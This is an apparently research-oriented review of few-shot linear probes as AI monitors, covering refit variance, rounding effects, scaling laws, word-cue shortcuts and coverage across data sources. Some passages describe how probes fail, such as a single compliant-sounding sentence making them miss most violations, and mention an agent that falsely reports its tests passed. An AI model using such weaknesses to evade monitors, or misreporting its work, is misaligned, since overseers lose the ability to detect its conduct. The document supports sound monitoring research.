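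Tests of the 1/N law covered images, tabular data, text and models that combine images with text, with 50 vectors fitted at each of several values of N, the number of negative examples, between 10 and 300. The variance fell in every setting, though not always as fast as 1/N. In one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the fitted curves imply that going from 10 to 300 negatives reduced the variance about 21-fold for mean-difference probes and 7-fold for logistic regression, compared with 30-fold under an exact 1/N law. The theorem describes large N, so a slower decline in small samples doesn't contradict it, but developers shouldn't count on the full reduction.

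Keeping the positives fixed is the more serious restriction for a few-shot probe. If both classes vary equally, increasing the negatives from 50 to 5,000 lowers the total variance of a mean-difference probe with five positives by only 9%. A developer who redraws only the negatives would see the probe barely change, even though another five positives could give a very different one.

In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of positive examples and found that more of them generally made the probe's direction and scores more stable. They point out that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

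### Why yes-or-no results settle more slowly

To summarize a concept vector, researchers usually take the images of one class, such as zebras, and report the share for which moving the activation slightly along the vector would raise the model's score for that class. In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of this share stopped falling as they added negative examples, even though the vector itself kept getting more stable.

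They attribute this to borderline images, whose effect is close to zero. If an image's effect would be exactly zero with unlimited negatives, the sign of the measured effect depends only on noise, and halving the noise doesn't change the odds. If the effect is merely close to zero, more negatives eventually help. For a true effect of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 1/√N, where N is the number of negatives, the sign is wrong 46% of the time with 100 negatives, 16% with 10,000 and almost never with a million.

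The same reasoning applies to a monitor, because an alarm also depends on whether a continuous score crosses a threshold. A small change in the weights barely affects AUROC but can flip the result for every case close to the threshold. How many alarms change depends on how much traffic scores near the threshold, which the developer can check without labels.

Averaging the share over s independent runs divides its variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend putting a fixed supply of random examples into one fit to get a stable direction, but dividing it among several fits and averaging the results to get a stable share. In both cases the positives stay the same, so averaging can't remove the variation that comes from which positives were collected.

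### Fifty draws of ten pairs

The compliance audit did vary the positives. In each of 20 domains, Sadhu and colleagues drew ten training pairs at random 50 times, fitted a mean-difference probe on each draw and scored all 50 probes on the same test cases. The standard deviation within a domain averaged 0.014 for AUROC and 0.019 for F1, which depends on a threshold. Some draws were further off, and the researchers estimate that a developer who draws ten pairs at random would get an AUROC within about 0.08 of the typical result.

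This is good evidence that ten pairs can give stable average performance, at least on an easy task. It probably understates the variation a little, because the draws came from a limited pool and overlapped. In the smallest domain, which had about 29 training pairs, two draws of ten would share three or four pairs on average. A developer without the audit's extra labels for choosing the layer and threshold could also see more variation.

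The 50 probes could have similar AUROC or F1 scores and still flag different cases. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian example with ten examples per class, AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.01, close to the audit's figure, yet two such probes share only about 10% of their false alarms at a 1% FPR. The audit's probes may well have agreed much more than this, because the directions for the 20 domains were nearly the same and a single direction fitted on all of them did as well as separate ones. Comparing the alarms case by case would show how much the probes agreed.

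Stability also depended on where the ten pairs came from. In another test, Sadhu and colleagues pooled ten sources of compliance and safety data and tested the probe on an unseen eleventh. Ten pairs drawn from the whole pool gave an average AUROC of 0.556 ± 0.050 over three draws. Ten pairs from each source, about 100 in total, gave 0.707 ± 0.023. So the finding that any ten pairs will do holds within one domain but doesn't extend to a probe meant for many kinds of data.

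### When only the arithmetic changes

A probe can give different verdicts on the same prompt even if nobody refits it. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. On a GPU, the order can depend on how many requests the server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. The rounding also depends on how many bits the computer uses for each number.

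Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or ordinary. The study varied the batch size and the number format, then compared each probe's verdicts on the same inputs between pairs of runs:

| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | When the text matched | When the text differed | Change in accuracy |
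|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

(The text counts as matching if the two runs had the same token at all four positions.)

Rounding errors rarely changed a verdict directly; they mostly did so by changing the text the model wrote. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model writes, and everything after that may differ. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size led the model to write a different token by the 20th position in 25% of cases. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

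Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy. At the 20th token, about as many verdicts went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the total number that changed was nine times the net change in correct verdicts. AUROC changed by at most 0.0005. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts case by case.

In this study the right answer depended only on the prompt, so if a verdict changed between two runs, it was wrong in one of them. A deception monitor's verdict, however, should change if the model lies in one run and tells the truth in the other. To separate these warranted changes from errors, a developer can save the generated text and run it through the model again with fixed settings before scoring it.

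Khatri trained each of these probes only once, on hundreds or thousands of examples, so the study can't show how rounding compares with refitting. For a few-shot probe applied to prompts, rounding is almost certainly a smaller problem than the choice of training examples. Rounding changed about one verdict in 1,300 at the end of the prompt, far fewer than a new set of five positives would change in the Gaussian example. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding than the probes in the study, because they have strict thresholds and are used on harder cases.

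### A refitting test

A developer can test stability without collecting more labels, provided there are at least four or so positives:

1. Save a large sample of unlabelled traffic, preferably 10,000 cases or more, and score every probe on the same saved activations.
2. Split the labelled examples at random into two halves with equal shares of positives. Keep paraphrases and variants of one scenario in the same half. Fit a probe on each half, and redo every choice that depends on labels, including the layer and the penalty.
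3. Set each threshold to flag the same share of the traffic, such as the top 1%. Record the correlation between the two probes' scores and the share of alarms they have in common.
4. Repeat this for many random splits. Then change one thing at a time, such as only the seed, only the negatives or only the batch size, to find the main cause of any disagreement.

Each half contains only half of the examples, so the test makes the final probe look less stable than it is. For mean-difference probes there is a simple correction. If the scores of the two half-size probes have a correlation of c on ordinary traffic, two full-size probes fitted on separate data should have a correlation of about

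2c / (1 + c)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliable a test would be if it were twice as long. In the Gaussian example with ten examples per class, the two halves correlate at 0.29 on negatives. The formula gives 0.44 for full-size probes, which matches a direct calculation. It assumes independent examples and traffic that is almost entirely negative.

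Leaving out one example at a time is more common but is a much weaker test of stability. With ten examples per class, two probes that each omit a different example from each class share eight of their nine examples in that class. In the Gaussian example, their scores on negatives have a correlation of about 0.94, compared with only 0.44 for probes fitted on separate data. Leaving one out is still useful for finding a single influential example. If removing one positive changes the alarms a lot, the probe depends heavily on that example, and it's worth checking its label and reading it closely.

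With three positives, the halves are too small to show much, and a single positive can't be split. The developer can then vary only the negatives, the seed and the layer. If the probe is unstable under those changes, the developer has a reason not to rely on it, but a stable result still leaves the largest source of variation, the choice of positives, untested.

### What averaging can fix

Averaging the scores of several probes reduces the noise that is independent between them. This suits non-linear probes whose results depend on their initial weights, because a developer can train ten probes from different seeds on the same examples and average their scores instead of trying to pick the best one. The developer should first put the scores on a common scale, or the probe with the largest weights will dominate the average.

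Averaging refits of a mean-difference probe on the same examples does not improve it. Averaging all the probes that each leave out one positive example gives exactly the probe fitted on all the positives, and averaging over random resamples gives almost the same probe.

Averaging probes helps if each is trained on different examples, but the improvement then comes from the extra labels. The ten toxicity probes have an average cosine of 0.25, which suggests that each consists of a shared direction plus unrelated noise. If so, averaging them would raise the cosine with the shared direction from 0.5 to about 0.88. But the ten probes together require 5,000 labelled replies, and a single probe trained on all of them would probably do about as well.

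Disagreement between refits can also help an operator decide how to handle individual cases. If nine of ten refits flag a conversation, the result doesn't depend much on which examples the developer used. If only five flag it, the system could send it to a stronger monitor or a person. But refits also share mistakes. For example, refits on different halves of the ChatGPT dataset would all learn the same punctuation cue, so their agreement would be no more reliable than the output of a single probe.

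## How accuracy grows with labels and model size

More labels usually make a probe more accurate, but the gain depends on the task, the model and the probe's design. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured this gain on 20 open-weight models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They fitted two probe designs on each model, using training sets of 32 to a million labels. About half the labels were positive, so even the smallest set had around 16 positives.

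On many publicly available safety datasets, probes were nearly perfect from the start or were still improving when the labels ran out. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets, each with up to a million labels.

### Minimal pairs

All six datasets consist of minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. In the truth dataset, for example, one text correctly states that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the other replaces "Army" with "Marine Corps", which makes it false.

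Pairs like this remove shortcuts based on single words. If a test set takes harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, any word more common in one collection gives a clue to the label. In a minimal pair, each shared word appears once with each label, so it gives no clue. The changed words could still reveal the label, but in the truth dataset every false answer is a true answer for someone else.

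The sycophancy dataset turns these facts into conversations in which a user makes a true or false claim and the assistant agrees in the same words. The policy violation dataset presents the same content twice, once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't. The general harm dataset pairs a harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as printing passable twenty-pound notes and printing stage money. The last two datasets place such requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply, or inside data that an agent reads, such as an email.

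Claude wrote the general-harm pairs while a script tracked words that kept appearing on one side, but some word cues remained. Pairs with "own" only in the harmless text outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmful text by 14,815. Further editing reduced the difference to 5,988, out of about 520,000 pairs.

Minimal pairs are an established way to test language models. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small changes by hand to examples from ten datasets, usually to change the right answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on the changed examples than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues warn that such tests can reveal errors in a classifier's decision boundary but can't confirm that the boundary is correct.

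### The two laws

Wu and Wei measure a probe's error as E = 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 0. Their first law describes the error with a million labels, which they treat as the lowest a probe can reach on a given model:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error for a one-billion-parameter model, and α sets how fast the error falls as models grow. For the truth task on Qwen2.5, a family of seven models from Alibaba, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so doubling the model size lowers this floor by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 on the smallest model to 0.056 on the largest.

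The second law describes how the error approaches the floor as the number of labels, D, increases:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

The gap between the error from guessing and the floor is 0.5 − E(N). After training on D labels, the fraction of that gap that remains is B / (B + D√N), where N is the number of parameters and B is 3,400 for this task and model family. The fraction is 1 with no labels, one half when D = B/√N, and approaches zero as labels are added. Because D appears only in the product D√N, a model with four times as many parameters needs half as many labels to close the same fraction of its gap.

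For the 72-billion-parameter model, √N is about 8.5 and the error floor is 0.15 × 72^(−0.22), or about 0.059. With 32 labels, the remaining fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 272), or 0.93, so the error is 0.059 + 0.441 × 0.93 = 0.47 and the AUROC is 0.53, barely better than guessing. With 1,000 labels, the remaining fraction falls to 0.29 and the AUROC rises to about 0.815.

Solving the second law for D gives the number of labels needed to reach a target error E*:

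D = (B/√N) · (0.5 − E*) / (E* − E(N))

Reaching an AUROC of 0.90 on the largest model should take about 3,900 labels, but in the experiments it took about 2,900. An AUROC of 0.95 would require an error below the floor, and the probe did not reach that AUROC even with a million labels.

### How well the laws fit

The first law fits the seven Qwen2.5 models closely, with no error more than 0.012 from the curve. The second is less accurate: over 70 combinations of model and label count, it is off by 0.030 (root mean square) and by 0.115 at worst. It underestimates accuracy on the largest model when there are hundreds of labels. With about 790 labels, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.85, while the law gives 0.79.

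Most of the error comes from using one constant B for all seven models. Fitting each model separately reduces the typical error to 0.017. With separate fits, a probe on the smallest model needs about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor, and a probe on the largest needs about 240. With the shared constant, the estimates would be about 4,900 and 400.

Both laws also fit the other four model families and the other five tasks once A, α and B are refitted. When fitted on the smaller models in a family, the laws predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases for probes with the most labels, but in 47% of cases across all label counts from 32 upwards. They are therefore less dependable for a developer with few labels.

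Wu and Wei used three random seeds for each combination. The seed determines which examples the probe is trained on and, for one of the two designs, their order. On general harm, the median standard deviation between seeds was only 0.0003 in AUROC. But this median covers every label count up to a million, so it gives little idea of the spread at 32 labels.

The intervals for the fitted constants come from resampling the three seeds. For B on the truth task, the 90% interval is 3,053 to 3,879. Resampling three values captures only two thirds of the true variance on average, so these intervals are probably too narrow. They also leave out the error from the formula itself.

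### The best design for few labels

The worked example is for an all-layer probe, which reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. Anthropic developed this design for its constitutional classifiers. The other design is a last-token probe, which is logistic regression on the final token's activation at one layer. It needs far fewer labels to get half-way to its floor:

| Qwen2.5 model, by parameters | Half-way point, all-layer probe | Half-way point, last-token probe |
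|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8,177 | 1,788 |
| 1.5 billion | 2,036 | 395 |
| 3 billion | 975 | 127 |
| 7 billion | 2,132 | 99 |
| 14 billion | 846 | 65 |
| 32 billion | 1,356 | 63 |
| 72 billion | 243 | 15 |

On the largest model with 32 labels, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's. The all-layer probe was close to chance, so the last-token probe must have reached roughly 0.8. The 0.53 in the worked example is therefore due more to a probe design poorly suited to 32 labels than to a limit on few-shot probes.

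The all-layer probe overtakes the last-token probe at about 10,000 labels on the three largest models and about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its lead is 0.08 on the smallest model and less than 0.005 on the two largest. The last-token probe is therefore the better starting point for a developer with a few dozen labels. Probes that learn how much weight to give each token also do worse than the last-token probe when labels are scarce. On the three models tested, their error was 0.03 to 0.07 higher with 100 labels, but lower with 10,000.

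One likely reason is the number of weights to fit. On the largest model, the all-layer probe has 655,360 and the last-token probe has 8,192. Shrinkage may matter too, because Wu and Wei tried penalties up to 1,000 for the last-token probe but almost none for the all-layer probe. But the number of weights can't explain the trend with model size, because the last-token probe has nine times as many weights on the largest model as on the smallest, yet its half-way point falls from 1,788 labels to 15. This fits the earlier point that the strength of the signal relative to the noise matters more than the number of entries in an activation.

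The last-token probe also improves more gradually, so Wu and Wei raise both B and D√N in its law to a power g. Across the five families, g is between 0.54 and 0.79 on the truth task. In the Gaussian model of a mean-difference probe, AUROC at first rises above 0.5 in proportion to the square root of the number of labels, which corresponds to g = ½. The value of g matters for very small training sets. When a probe does little better than guessing, cutting the labels from 32 to 8 leaves a quarter of its gain over guessing if g is 1, and half if g is ½. Both figures are extrapolations, because Wu and Wei tested no training set with fewer than 32 labels.

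The 20 models are base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. Deployed models have, and they seem much easier to probe. The last-token probe had a lower error on the assistant version of Qwen2.5 than on the base version at every size. According to the fitted curves, 32 labels bring the probe 71% of the way to its floor on the 7-billion-parameter assistant, compared with 32% on the base model of that size. This may be because the probe reads the token just before the assistant's reply, where a trained assistant is already preparing its answer.

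### Does model size always help?

Other work supports the trend with model size, though less uniformly. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes in 25 models on 67 sets of minimal pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probes succeeded on 13% of the sets in the weakest model and 94% in the best, and model size was the best predictor of success. Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that spam probes often needed fewer positive examples on larger Qwen3 models.

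In contrast, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found little benefit from size among larger models. With 90 labels, its probes had AUROCs of 0.894 and 0.887 on Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters, and 0.823 and 0.826 on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion.

For the truth task, part of the trend probably comes from which facts the models have learned. A probe can't recognise a false statement about an obscure film if the model has learned nothing about the film. Wu and Wei did not remove such facts from the truth dataset. For sycophancy, they kept only facts that a model with half a billion parameters classified correctly, and the fitted floor on the largest model is about 0.02, compared with 0.06 for truth. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the lower floor suggests that the truth results overstate how hard it is to detect false statements when the model has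 learned the relevant facts.

### The same 32 labels on public datasets

The number of labels needed varies widely between tasks. These are the numbers the all-layer probe needed to reach an AUROC of 0.85 on two Qwen2.5 models:

| Task | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | 330 | 36 |
| Prompt injection | 1,600 | 79 |
| Sycophancy | 1,400 | 440 |
| Truth | 16,000 | 790 |
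| Jailbreak | 61,000 | 1,400 |
| Policy violation | 11,000 | 2,800 |

Public datasets are much easier than the truth task. Wu and Wei ran the all-layer probe on 14 of them with the 7-billion-parameter model. With 32 labels, its median AUROC was 0.90. For the same design, model and number of labels, the second law gives 0.51 on the truth task.

They also tested a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words and two-word phrases in a text, not the order they appear in. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14 datasets. A probe's high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

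The comparison slightly favors the bag-of-words classifier, which was trained on far more than 32 labels. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word-based classifiers get much worse when labels are few, when the test contains keywords missing from training, or when both classes use the same words. With only 32 examples, most of the words a word-based classifier has to handle are missing from its training data. A probe can do better because the language model has already learned which words have similar meanings.

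### Are few-shot successes a result of easy tests?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones taken from different datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on similar test data, and a classifier based on word counts usually exceeded 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests but keep their structure, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so they had relied heavily on phrasing.

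*ObserverBench* (2026) rejected a test set for telling unsafe assistance from harmless discussion of the same security topic, because a word-based classifier and a linear probe both solved it, even on topics left out of training. It notes that more examples with the same wording patterns would not have fixed the problem. The replacement test keeps the requested action the same and changes whether the user has authorisation. The probe was not few-shot, but training it on fewer labels would not have removed the wording cue.

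The evidence for few-shot probes has the same weakness. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe spam as a relatively simple concept, and their email collection comes from a 2006 paper on filtering spam with word counts. Sadhu and colleagues found that a bag-of-words classifier that never saw the rules could solve four of seven public compliance benchmarks. In their tests on unseen sources, a probe built from ten pairs per source and a bag-of-words classifier both averaged an AUROC of 0.728.

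That average hides one large difference, on Sadhu and colleagues' main compliance dataset, where the probe reached 0.783 and the bag-of-words classifier 0.523. They attribute this to having removed the word cues, but a bag-of-words classifier trained on that dataset still reached 0.896. It seems more likely that the cues remained but differed from those in the other datasets, and that the probe's direction transferred better than a list of words.

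The results on general harm are also evidence that not every few-shot success depends on word cues. The minimal pairs in that task remove most of these cues, yet a probe trained on 36 labels reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the largest model.

### Real traffic has easy cues too

Minimal pairs may be harder than any input a monitor usually receives, since most people who ask about cooking don't use nearly the same words as someone asking how to make a weapon. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that many word cues carry real information. "Amazing", for example, usually signals a favourable review, even though it can be sarcastic. The paper adds that balancing every combination of words in a dataset would leave nothing to learn. Its argument mainly concerns training data, but it also applies to tests, because a test made only of minimal pairs ignores cues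 that a monitor could legitimately use.

Whether a cue helps in deployment depends on where it comes from. People who want to forge money may well mention banknotes, so that cue will appear in real traffic, at least until they learn to avoid it. But if harmful test requests are all short commands because the test writers chose that style, the style may disappear in deployment. Kramár and colleagues found that their Gemini probes were fragile when production inputs differed from the training data.

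Ordinary traffic also contains many innocent uses of alarming words. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, and 40% to 80% triggered false alarms. A test set with few such questions can make a probe look much more accurate than it would be in use.

There is less reason to expect deception to show in the wording. An agent can report that all tests passed in exactly the same words whether the report is true or false. Results on truth and sycophancy are therefore probably a better guide to how a deception probe will perform than results on public datasets of harmful requests.

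A developer can check for this problem by fitting a bag-of-words classifier on the same few labels, then testing it and the probe on ordinary conversations and on a few dozen hand-written minimal pairs. If the probe does well on the conversations but no better than chance on the pairs, it is probably responding to topic or wording. It could still be useful as a low-compute first filter, but its alarms would be poor evidence that a model is being deceptive.

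## Whether a few examples represent what the probe will meet

A probe can give nearly the same results every time a developer refits it and still fail on kinds of cases missing from its training examples. In the compliance audit, redrawing the ten training pairs barely changed a probe's AUROC within the main dataset. But when Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction on 320 examples from that dataset and applied it to cases about lawyers' professional conduct, AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.40, somewhat worse than guessing.

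Coverage is how well the training examples represent the kinds of cases the probe will be used on. It is separate from sample noise. Adding examples of one kind makes the probe more accurate on that kind, but may do little for a kind that shifts activations in another direction. For the same reason, synthetic copies of scarce positive examples can reduce noise without improving coverage.

In the Gaussian example, a probe with exactly the right direction for false claims ranks evasive wording no better than chance if false claims and evasive wording shift activations in perpendicular directions. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.25, the probe's AUROC on evasions is only 0.76, and training it on more false claims would not help. A probe trained on five evasions and five negatives in 100 dimensions has an AUROC of 0.93 on evasions.

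A few examples represent the cases a probe will meet if both shift the model's activations in a similar way. A developer has to measure this, because reading the training texts does not reliably show it. Anthropic built its sleeper-agent probes from generic questions that contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour, yet the probes predicted that behaviour almost perfectly.

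### Three concepts and fourteen test sets

In October 2026, Checkervarty measured the effect of coverage for three concepts: whether a conversation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. There were fourteen test sets, four to six per concept, and each held one kind of conversation. The high-stakes sets included doctor–patient dialogues and records of an AI calling software tools. Each instruction-following set isolated one way to fail, such as refusing a harmless question or contradicting a document the user had supplied. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the main probes read activations from Gemma-3-27B.

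To compare how fast the probes learned, Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k sets how abruptly it rises. The half-gain size m is the number of examples that brings half of the improvement from L to U. It measures speed and says nothing about quality. If L is 0.5 and U is 0.95, a probe at its half-gain size has an AUROC of only 0.725.

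The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes content, 22 for harmful content and 164 for instruction-following. That could mean that instruction-following is simply harder to learn. To find out, Checkervarty built three training sets for each test set. One had only examples of the test set's own kind, one had the whole mixture of kinds, and one had the mixture without the test set's own kind. The table gives medians for examples written by language models, followed by medians for real examples from existing datasets:

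| Concept | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | Share of gain kept without own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 95% / 95% |
| Harmful | 7 / 9 | 18 / 20 | 90% / 76% |
| Instruction | 11 / 17 | 117 / 75 | 67% / 51% |

(The figures for mixtures differ from 22 and 164 because this test used fewer learning curves.)

Probes for all three concepts learned about equally fast from examples of the right kind, but at different rates from mixed examples. A high-stakes probe learned almost as much about doctor–patient dialogues from other high-stakes conversations as from the dialogues themselves. An instruction probe learned much less about one kind of failure from examples of other kinds than from examples of that kind, so most of a mixed training set was of limited use for any given test. On the generated data, instruction probes needed about ten times as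 many mixed examples as the other probes, but only 1.6 times as many of the right kind. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap (on a log scale) to coverage on the generated data, and 66% on real examples.

The number of kinds doesn't explain this. High-stakes and harmful content each had four kinds, which looked as different from one another as the six instruction kinds did, and their average directions were about as close to perpendicular. As with the truth probes of Ying and colleagues, a low cosine between two kinds' directions did not show whether one kind could stand in for the other.

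Adding generated examples can make a probe worse if the prompt doesn't specify which kinds to write. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote instruction examples from a general description of the concept, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.78 with 80 examples, then fell to 0.71 with 590. AUROC reached 0.88 when the prompt listed the six kinds of examples.

The figure of 7 to 11 examples counts only those used for fitting. Checkervarty also used 290 to 1,908 real labelled conversations per concept, from the same sources as the test sets, to decide when to stop training. The real-data curves are more reassuring on this point, because their probes used a generated set for stopping and still had median half-gain sizes of 9 to 17. Individual estimates are rough, and for a third of the curves that rose at all, the upper end of the 95% interval for the half-gain size is more than ten times the lower end.

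Probes trained on generated examples also did worse than probes trained on real ones, even when the examples were of the right kind, and adding more didn't fix this. Real examples of the right kind brought the fitted level to 0.99 or 1.00 on every test set, while generated ones levelled off at medians of 0.84 for instruction-following, 0.96 for harmful content and 0.95 for high-stakes content. A developer can therefore list every kind correctly and still lose accuracy because the invented conversations differ from real ones.

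### A transfer test without deployment data

Checkervarty also proposes a way to estimate the need for coverage before the monitored model has any traffic:

1. List the K kinds of conversation that the concept includes.
2. Have a language model write labelled examples of each kind, and record the kind of every example.
3. Fit a probe on one kind and measure its AUROC on the other kinds. Repeat this for each kind and take the median, T.
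4. Estimate how many times more examples a mixture needs than a single kind does:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If T is 1, every kind can replace every other, and R is 1. If T is 0.5, a probe trained on one kind does no better than guessing on the rest, and R equals K. The formula is just a straight line between these two cases. Multiplying R by 7 to 17, the range of own-kind medians in the study, gives an estimated half-gain size for the mixture.

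On real examples, the formula came within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of 14 test sets. On generated examples, which are all a developer has before deployment, it did so for only 8 of 13. For instruction-following, T was 0.80 on generated examples, which gives an R of 3.0 and, with 11 examples per kind, an estimated half-gain size of 33. The measured median was 117.

The error comes from T being too high on generated data. T was 0.59 on real instruction examples, and the other two concepts also transferred worse on real data, with T falling from 0.86 to 0.75 for harmful content and from 0.98 to 0.87 for high-stakes content. One likely reason is that a single language model wrote all the kinds in each set, so its style made them more alike than real conversations from different sources. A developer should therefore treat a low T as a clear warning but be less reassured by a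 high one.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusal scored close to chance on the other five kinds of instruction, but a probe trained on those five kept 85% of its gain on refusals. Step 3 fits a probe on each kind and scores it on every other kind, so a developer can check transfer in both directions from the same results.

The test is better at comparing concepts than kinds within a concept. Within instruction-following, T had almost no correlation with the number of examples each kind needed. The test also can't reveal a kind the developer failed to list, and for deception by a capable model, an unlisted kind may matter most.

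### Thirty-two labels from deployment

A developer who has some deployment traffic can label a little of it and continue training the probe on those examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tested this on their high-stakes probes, which they first trained on about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o. Without any deployment labels, mean AUROC was 0.91. Adding 32 labelled examples from the dataset under test raised it to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it to more than 0.97, above every language-model monitor in the comparison.

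The synthetic data remained useful. Probes trained only on the deployment labels did much worse when there were few labels, and slightly worse even with 256. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results by training on the synthetic data first and then for 20 more passes on the deployment examples. Mixing the two sets was slightly worse, perhaps because 32 deployment examples make up only 0.4% of the mixture.

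The 32 labels probably helped more by correcting differences between GPT-4o's invented conversations and real ones than by adding missing kinds of high-stakes conversation. Checkervarty used the same four datasets and found that training on some high-stakes kinds largely makes up for leaving out others. Some of the probe's mistakes also fit this explanation. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and stopped when the researchers removed the word "emergency". They had already filtered the synthetic data for such cues, but some remained.

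These results are for high-stakes conversations, which are common and fairly easy to spot. Half of the 32 examples were positive. If the target behaviour appeared in only one conversation in 10,000, a developer reading at random would have to read about 160,000 to find 16 positives. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers discarded cases it rated as ambiguous, which probably made the test easier than real traffic.

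### Ten pairs across ten sources

The compliance audit tested a harder form of transfer, in which no labels come from the target. Of the eleven sources that Sadhu and colleagues used, four were about compliance with rules and seven about harmful content, and each took a turn as the unseen one:

| Training pairs | Mean AUROC on the unseen source |
|---|---|
| 10 in total | 0.556 |
| 20 in total | 0.615 |
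| 10 from each source | 0.707 |
| Full training pool | 0.728 |

Random directions averaged 0.557 when the researchers chose the best layer for each. Probes trained on ten pairs in total, or about one per source, therefore did no better than a random direction with a well-chosen layer. Most of the improvement came with ten pairs per source. That is close to the number Checkervarty found a probe needs for examples of its own kind, although the two studies measure different things.

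The bag-of-words classifier that matched the 0.728 average did much worse than the probe on the main compliance dataset but much better on the legal cases, where it scored 0.865 and the probe 0.549. The tie means that reading activations brought no overall advantage on unfamiliar sources, but it doesn't show that the probe had learned only vocabulary, because the two scored so differently on individual datasets.

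Transfer disappeared when the researchers left out a whole family of sources. Probes trained on the compliance data averaged 0.552 on harmful content. Probes trained on harmful content averaged 0.476 on compliance, with 0.31 on the legal cases and 0.29 on the financial ones. At 0.29, a probe ranks the acceptable case above the violation 71% of the time. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.71, but a developer without labels from the new source has no way to know that. (Alarm thresholds transferred even less well than rankings.)

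### When the rule changes and the verdict does not

A training set can include the right topics and still lack the combinations that decide the label. The audit's compliance probes did equally well with the written rule, without it, and with a rule from a different field, because the scenario alone usually revealed the label.

Sadhu and colleagues wrote 800 cases to separate rule from scenario, and these cases show what such a probe misses. In one template, a rule lets a bank make simplified checks on dormant accounts below $1,000 for retail customers and below $5,000 for institutions. Simplified checks on a dormant account with $2,500 therefore break the rule if the account is retail but not if it is institutional. A second version of the rule swaps the limits, which reverses both verdicts. To get all four verdicts right, a detector has to identify the type of account, look up its limit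 and compare that limit with the balance.

Fast detectors of other types failed too. Latent Policy Guard, a language-model classifier built to apply a written policy, identified the correct clause in 91% to 95% of cases. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one that allowed the conduct, its verdict changed in only 7.1% of the cases it had flagged. An 8-billion-parameter language model had an AUROC of 0.507 when its answer was limited to one token. It reached 0.849 on a sample of 160 cases when it could reason step by step, so the task is solvable.

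The danger for a developer is that a policy changes after the probe is trained. If a company extends its limit on storing personal data from 90 days to two years, a probe of this type will probably keep flagging data stored for 400 days. The training examples could include both rules, but probes trained on such examples still did poorly, so a monitor that reasons about the rule seems a better choice for this task.

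The layout of a text can matter as much as its content. The audit's probes read the last token of texts that normally ended with the scenario, and their AUROC fell from about 0.95 to 0.67 when the researchers moved the rule to the end. Adding one sentence in the tone of a law-abiding organisation made the probe miss 72% of the violations it had previously caught, compared with 3% for a bag-of-words classifier.

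### Forced and spontaneous misbehaviour

Since real misbehaviour is scarce, developers often train probes on misbehaviour they have forced. They may write a lie and run it through the model as if it were the model's reply, or instruct the model to lie. Examples are on-policy if the monitored model produced the text itself and off-policy if the text came from another source. A lie told on instruction falls in between, because the model produced the text but was told to deceive.

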